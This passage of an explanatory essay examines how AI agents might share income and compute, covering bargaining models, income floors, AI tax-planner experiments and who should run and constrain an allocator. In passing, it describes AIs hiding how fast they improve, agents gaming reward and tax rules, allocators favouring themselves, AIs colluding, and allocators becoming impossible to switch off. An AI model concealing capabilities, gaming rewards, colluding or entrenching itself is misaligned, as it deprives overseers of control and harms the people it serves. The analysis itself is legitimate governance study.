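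A large joint product removes A's reason to leave an equal split, as when the three agents make 200 together. Whether AI progress has this effect depends on which abilities improve. Better communication among agents would raise what they make together. Better copying could make an equal split less stable, because an agent that can make its own partners needs the others less. If A came to make 120 alone, the three would have to make at least 360 together for A's equal share to match that.

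Weak agents can also form alliances. Suppose a strong agent spends 2.5 units on a contest in which *m* is 2. An agent that spends 1 unit against it has a 14 percent chance of winning, while three such agents that pool their spending have a 59 percent chance. Hundreds of agents joined forces in the evaluation METR described, which suggests that AI agents may find it easier to form alliances than people do.

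But an alliance then has to divide its winnings. If any two of three equally strong agents can overpower the third, two of them can take all 120 units and get 60 each instead of 40. The excluded agent can then offer one of the pair 70 to change sides. No division is safe from every pair, which means the game has an empty core. Equal power therefore does not guarantee that equal incomes will last either, unless agents expect anyone they betray to betray them later.

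A shared commitment to equality weakens some threats to leave. Dutta and Ray require groups that leave to follow the same egalitarian rules as the society they left, like workers who quit one cooperative to start another. In one of their examples, scaled up here, agent A can make 100 with either of two partners, who make nothing without it, and all three together also make 100. The core gives A everything, because it can play one partner off against the other. If a breakaway pair had to share equally, A could get only 50 by leaving, so it would have to accept any division that gave it more than 50. The rule would not stop an agent from leaving if it could do better alone.

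### A floor in place of equality

A guaranteed minimum requires the strong to give up less than an equal income does. In the original example, the highest minimum that all three agents would accept is 30, and B and C would have only 12.5 each if A left. More generally, *Axiomatizations of Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution on the domain of convex games (2021)* shows that in convex games, Dutta and Ray's division gives the poorest agent the highest income possible within the core.

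A floor also remains stable under larger differences in strength than an equal income does. In the contest with a threefold advantage, A would pay B up to 43.8 units but would fight rather than pay 50. With a tenfold advantage, a floor of 15 would still be stable.

Agents that don't know how strong they will be have a further reason to agree to an income floor. A company might support a floor because its own agent could be obsolete next year. This works best if the companies sign before they learn who is ahead, and if a court will enforce the contract against the winners.

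None of this helps an agent that contributes nothing and can't fight. Its income floor depends entirely on enforcement or the others' goodwill. A floor is therefore the most promising answer to moderate differences in power, but it gives little protection against extreme ones.

### If people are the weaker party

People might one day be in that position. If AI agents could make everything they wanted without human help, people would be like the third agent in Lim's example, and no division that paid them would be in the core. In the jungle, they would choose last and get whatever the AIs did not want. On Hume's account, they would depend on kindness, which he did not think was reliable. He observed that Europeans who felt far superior to Native Americans had thrown off the restraints of humanity as well as justice.

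People now control the chips, the power stations and the courts, so their position is more like that of A in the five-day example, who is strong today and likely to become weaker. They would have little reason to rely on an AI's promise to support them later if nothing could make the AI keep it. In the model, people therefore have a reason to act while they are strong, and AIs have a reason to hide how quickly they are improving.

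People could also act early without attacking. They could keep control of the hardware that AIs depend on, which would limit how far the balance of power shifts. They could also slow the growth of AI capabilities until they had better ways to check what AIs would do with more power. Both are difficult if several countries or companies are competing, since each may fear falling behind.

The models also assume that every party wants as much as possible for itself. An AI that cared about people would have no reason to leave them with nothing, however strong it was.

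In a rich economy, even a little concern for people might be enough to keep them supported. If supporting everyone takes 100 units and total output is 1,000, support takes a tenth of output. If AIs raise output to 100,000, it takes a thousandth. But the same growth would leave people with much less to bargain with, so their income would increasingly depend on what the AIs wanted.

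## Who would decide the allocation, human institutions or an AI-run body

Somebody has to pay any income that AI agents receive, equal or not, and stop strong agents from taking it back. Even a market needs somebody to record who owns what. An allocator, a person or body with authority to divide compute and money, has to decide who counts as a recipient, what to share and which rule to use. It also needs a way to hear appeals and enforce its decisions.

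People could write the rules and let markets allocate compute and money. A human authority, such as a ministry, could instead decide the allocation with advice from AI, or an AI-run body could decide it itself.

| | Markets under human rules | Human authority with AI advice | AI-run body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives | Anyone with an accepted credential | Whoever officials register | Whoever the body recognises |
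| What it shares | Whatever owners sell, plus any starting budgets | Tax revenue or a public pool of compute | All the compute and money it controls |
| Rule | Prices | A rule officials choose after AI has tested several | A rule the AI sets and can revise |
| Appeal | Human reviewers, then courts | Officials, then courts | The same body, unless people keep a separate one |
| Enforcement | Fines and loss of credentials | Fines and taxes | Cutting off an agent's compute |

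Control over the list of recipients can matter more than the allocation rule. Under a rule of equal shares, an agent can collect extra shares by copying itself. An allocator could likewise enrich a favoured agent by registering its copies as separate recipients, while still following the rule exactly.

### Markets under rules that people set

Tomašev and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for human-made rules, in which agents would carry digital credentials. A marketplace could sign a statement that a selling agent had completed its past sales. The agent would store the statement and show it to new buyers, who could check the signature. Other credentials could certify a skill or access to a certain amount of compute. Buyers would still have to trust whoever issued the credential.

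Each agent would also have a lasting digital identifier that its owner could take from one platform to another. But the simplest identifiers need no registration, so an owner could create thousands. For payments meant for people, Tomašev and colleagues therefore add proof of personhood, which links an account to one human. BrightID does this through a network of people who vouch for each other, and Worldcoin does it by scanning irises.

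The proposed oversight system has three levels. Automated overseers would monitor transactions as they happen, enforce simple rules and flag anything suspicious. Other automated systems could briefly freeze an account and gather evidence. Human experts would decide only the hardest or most serious cases. All three levels would use tamper-proof records and standardized audit trails so that investigators could trace the cause of a problem.

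Suppose agents make 100 million transactions a day and the overseers flag one in 10,000 (the numbers are invented). If the second level settles 99 percent of the flagged cases, people have to review the remaining 100 each day. In a crash that produced 50 times as many flags, they would have to review 5,000, so human review is weakest in an emergency. Even in this design, AI makes nearly all the decisions.

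Tomašev and colleagues also want to limit how permeable the boundary is between the agent economy and the human one. If agents had their own currency, there could be a low cap on how much anyone could exchange for ordinary money. Risky industries could require agents to pass tests in a sealed environment before working in them.

Within such an economy, a government could create what Tomašev and colleagues call a "mission economy", in which agents earn money by advancing a public goal. They suggest starting with small trials, such as managing a university's energy grid or sharing out water in one farming district. The idea comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on public missions. Critics say such missions impose goals from above, pick winners and cause unintended harm, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that missions have yet to deliver results in many areas. An agent might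 also learn to collect the reward without doing the work. If a university paid for every unit of energy saved against a forecast, an agent could profit by inflating the forecast.

### What current law covers

Most of these measures would need new laws. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that governments could ban transactions with unregistered agents and hold a group of coordinated agents liable as a single entity, much like a company.

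Existing competition law covers some misconduct. The Sherman Act in the United States prohibits companies from agreeing to fix prices. If two companies' agents agreed to do so by email, the companies could be liable, although a court might first have to decide whether the agents' agreement counted as the companies' own. The law is harder to apply to agents that keep prices high without communicating, because matching a rival's price is generally legal without an agreement.

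Hoarding is also mostly legal. The Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, but a company usually breaks that rule only if it dominates a market and unfairly shuts out its rivals. A thousand agents that each bought a little more compute than they needed could cause a shortage without breaking the law. An agent currency could discourage this, for example by making unspent credits expire.

### An AI that learned to set taxes

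Researchers have tested AI allocators mainly on taxes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early experiment, simulated a small world where agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. An AI planner set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten periods. It returned the revenue to all agents in equal shares, so its tax rates also determined how much each agent received.

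The agents learned by trial and error to earn as much as they could for their effort. The planner learned to maximise

equality × productivity

Productivity is total income. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient and runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all have the same. Two agents with incomes of 10 and 90 have an equality of 0.2 and a score of 0.2 × 100, or 20. If a tax made their incomes equal and they kept working as before, the score would rise to 100. If they instead worked so much less that their total income fell to 15, the score would be 15, lower than with no tax. Zheng and colleagues found that equalising all incomes produced very low scores because the economy became so unproductive.

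They compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, write it as

tax rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

Here *G* is the weight society gives to an extra dollar for people above a certain income, *a* is larger when very high incomes are rarer, and *e* measures how much people reduce their earnings when taxes rise. If *G* is 0 and *a* is 2, the best rate is 67 percent when *e* is 0.25 and 50 percent when *e* is 0.5.

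The AI planner scored 16 percent higher than the Saez formula. A later paper by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), also titled *The AI Economist*, reported a 12 percent lead on the same measure in one world with four agents, and an 8 percent lead on the sum of the agents' welfare, weighted toward low earners. The agents had no options outside the simulation, whereas a real taxpayer could move abroad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that such rankings depend on this limit and on the chosen measure.

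The 2020 team also tested a fixed version of the AI's tax rates in two rounds of games with 58 and 57 paid human participants. The AI's taxes did about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity, where they had led in the simulation. On a measure that favoured poorer players, the AI's taxes beat every alternative. The participants couldn't trade with each other, and they sometimes blocked or trapped one another, which the simulated agents had not learned to do. The researchers used their own formulas to judge which tax was fairest and didn't ask the participants. Both papers warn against using these tax rates in a real economy.

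### A rule that won votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had people judge allocation rules they had played under. Four players each received some coins and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided it among them. After ten rounds under each of two rules, the players voted on which to use in a final paid round.

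The researchers trained an AI to design a rule that would win these votes. They trained it on simulated players that imitated real ones, then tested its rule against three that people had devised. The table applies those rules to an invented round in which a rich player pays in 5 of 10 coins, two poor players each pay in 1 of their 2, and a third poor player pays in nothing. The fund grows to 11.2 coins.

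| Rule | Rich player gets | Two poor payers get | Poor non-payer gets | Votes for the AI's rule against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.8 | 2.8 each | 2.8 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins paid | 8 | 1.6 each | 0 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins paid | 3.7 | 3.7 each | 0 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule resembled the one in the last row, but it paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins. When the players' starting coins were most unequal, the two rules were about equally popular.

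Equal shares lost by the widest margin. Under that rule, a player who pays in one coin gets only 0.4 back, so players gradually paid in less. This counts against paying everyone equally from a fund that depends on voluntary contributions, but it is less relevant to an income funded by a tax nobody can avoid.

Koster and colleagues also trained an AI on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. When starting coins were unequal, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group lost out. Overall, 57.2 percent of participants preferred the rule designed with realistic simulated players.

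### Language models as tax planners

Newer experiments use language models for both the planner and the taxpayers. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. Its planner did no better than the Saez formula or US federal taxes in the first 40 months but outperformed both after that. Inflation stayed at about 8 percent under the planner, while the Saez taxes produced the lowest inflation of the four systems tested.

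Karten and colleagues simulated 100 workers with incomes modelled on US data. In the main comparison, the planner's taxes raised their measure of welfare by 93 percent over US federal rates, while a version of the Saez approach raised it by 114 percent. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which reports an improvement over Saez. The researchers found the Saez version by adjusting the planner's own tax rates and keeping the best result, which made it hard to beat.

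| Experiment | Who lived under the rule | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Simulated agents, then people | Formulas, mainly equality × productivity |
| Koster and colleagues | People | The players' votes |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 language-model households | Equality × average wealth |
| Karten and colleagues | 100 language-model workers | Each worker's welfare divided by its income, added up |

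Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off, so a majority vote is also an incomplete test of fairness.

In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this research, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn that such results are only as reliable as the simulated people used to produce them. The choice of language model also matters, as it did in the town that Regmi and colleagues simulated.

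None of these planners divided the compute that the agents needed to run. Tomašev and colleagues cite simulations in which groups of agents had to share a common resource without exhausting it, but those agents governed themselves.

For now, the experiments support using AI as an adviser more than as a ruler. Koster's team could draw the rule their AI used as a simple chart, so officials could study the rule before adopting it. An AI adviser can still gain a lot of power if officials approve whatever it recommends, or if it chooses which options they see.

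### The case for letting AI decide

Speed is the strongest reason to let an AI-run body decide more of the allocation. If agents trade thousands of times a second, officials can't approve each decision. An AI allocator could also consider every agent's circumstances, while a ministry would have to rely on averages.

An AI allocator that makes decisions quickly shouldn't necessarily change its rules quickly. In Karten's simulation, workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to new taxes. Welfare reached 62 percent of the best possible level when the planner changed rates every 8 steps, and 90 percent when it changed them every 128 steps. People and companies also need time to plan, so it might be best for an AI to make individual decisions quickly under rules that change slowly.

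Supporters can also argue that an AI has no personal stake, since it has no relatives to hire and no use for a bribe. However, an allocator that runs on the same compute it hands out does have a stake, and it might favour itself, as the elected leaders did in the worlds that Zhang and Shang built. People could reduce this conflict by giving the allocator a separate, fixed supply of compute. Other kinds of favouritism might remain. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which agents learned on their own to favour members of their group.

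### Planning with a superintelligence

A blog post, *Why UBI Isn't Enough for Humans or ASI*, makes a bolder case for AI planning. The author expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, to depend for at least a decade on a fragile chip industry that can't run without people. If AI put 30 percent of workers out of a job in the early 2030s, a basic income of $15,000 a year would keep people fed but leave them little to spend on electronics. Companies and governments would also cut their spending, and chip factories would close. The author proposes that people and the superintelligence commit in advance to a cooperative plan for the economy.

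The economic figures are the author's assumptions, including that chipmakers receive 8 percent of wages but only 1 percent of a basic income. Americans earn more than $10 trillion a year in wages, so 8 percent would be over $800 billion, more than the $656 billion the post gives for worldwide chip revenue in 2024. The post also puts consumer spending on chips at about $120 billion, roughly 1 percent of those wages. At that rate, a dollar of basic income would help chipmakers about as much as a dollar of wages.

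The author also assumes that the industry needs about $300 billion a year to survive. The post's forecast for 2035 is $334 billion, including $37 billion from the basic income. Without that money the total would be $297 billion, just below what the industry needs, which is a reason to make the payments. According to the post, much of the damage would occur before the payments start, which is a reason to start them sooner.

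The post's evidence for planning is that Amazon, Walmart and Uber already use software to coordinate far more activity than Soviet planners could. But those companies plan only their own operations and still buy from others at market prices. Uber gets more drivers to a busy area by raising fares and letting drivers choose whether to go. Its software is better evidence that AI can set prices well than that an economy can do without prices.

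### How an AI allocator could go wrong

A company that owns the AI allocator could make the AI favor it by retraining it, rewriting its instructions or controlling the information it receives. If the AI divided $10 billion of compute a year, a 1 percent bias toward its owner would be worth $100 million a year. Auditors might not notice a bias that small among millions of decisions that differ for good reasons.

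The agents it governs could also game its rules. In Zheng's simulation, agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes because some higher tax brackets had lower rates. Suppose the tax is 50 percent on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20 percent on the rest. An agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 70. The planner still scored well, but real agents would have far more ways to avoid taxes.

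The blog post retells a famous story, possibly a legend, about Soviet nail factories. The factories made a few enormous nails when planners set targets by weight, and huge numbers of useless tiny ones when planners set targets by number.

More intelligence won't solve every problem of this kind. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that an auction can't guarantee honest bids, give goods to whoever values them most, and return all the money to the bidders at the same time. In the earlier auction for an hour of compute, one agent valued the hour at $8 and the other at $3, and the winner paid the loser's bid. If the allocator split that $3 equally between them, each would get $1.50. The loser could then bid $7, still lose, and collect $3.50 instead. An allocator that funds an equal income from its own auctions therefore gives agents a reason to lie, although with thousands of recipients, each would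 gain very little by lying.

People could also lose control of the allocator gradually. If hospitals, power companies and banks all got their compute from it, switching it off would shut them down too. Officials might keep the legal right to switch it off but never dare to do so. After a few years, perhaps nobody would know how to allocate compute without it.

### Who would constrain the allocator

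An allocator can't protect weak agents unless it can make the strongest ones obey. But a body with that much power could take everything for itself, so somebody has to constrain it. If a stronger body constrains it, that body needs a constraint too.

People could keep physical control of the chips and power supply. This is the most direct constraint, and it works even if the AI ignores its instructions. It weakens as people come to depend on the allocator, and it gives great power to whoever has that control.

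A narrow mandate would limit the damage from bad decisions. In Karten's simulation, the planner could change each tax rate by no more than 20 percentage points at a time. An allocator could have a similar limit, and its authority could expire every year unless people renewed it. But these limits work only if the allocator obeys them, so something else has to enforce them.

Dividing the allocation work among several bodies makes abuse harder. One could keep the list of recipients, a second could apply the rule and a third could hear appeals. They should have different owners and use different models, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Separate AIs might still learn to cooperate at everyone else's expense, as competing sellers learned to keep prices high without an agreement.

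Competition among allocators would let agents leave a corrupt one. This would protect productive agents, since any allocator would want them, but it would do little for agents that cost more than they contribute. It would also make equal incomes harder to sustain, because the most productive agents could leave an allocator that equalized incomes.

The most promising way to keep the allocator from abusing its power is to give it little force of its own. Tomašev and colleagues propose that regulators could revoke an offending agent's credentials and exclude it from the network. Many separate companies would then carry out the punishment by refusing to sell the agent compute or trade with it. If the allocator abused this power, the companies could ignore its orders. Hume similarly argued that human governments depend on their subjects' willingness to obey, because the subjects always outnumber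 them. An AI-run body that could enforce its decisions with copies of itself would not depend on anyone's consent in this way, so people should be especially reluctant to let it have its own enforcers.

A boycott works only if most companies join, but each could profit by secretly serving the excluded agent. Audit trails would help expose companies that did so. The boycott also has to begin while the agent still needs other people's chips and electricity. An agent that owned enough of both could ignore the boycott, and only a body with greater force could then make it obey.
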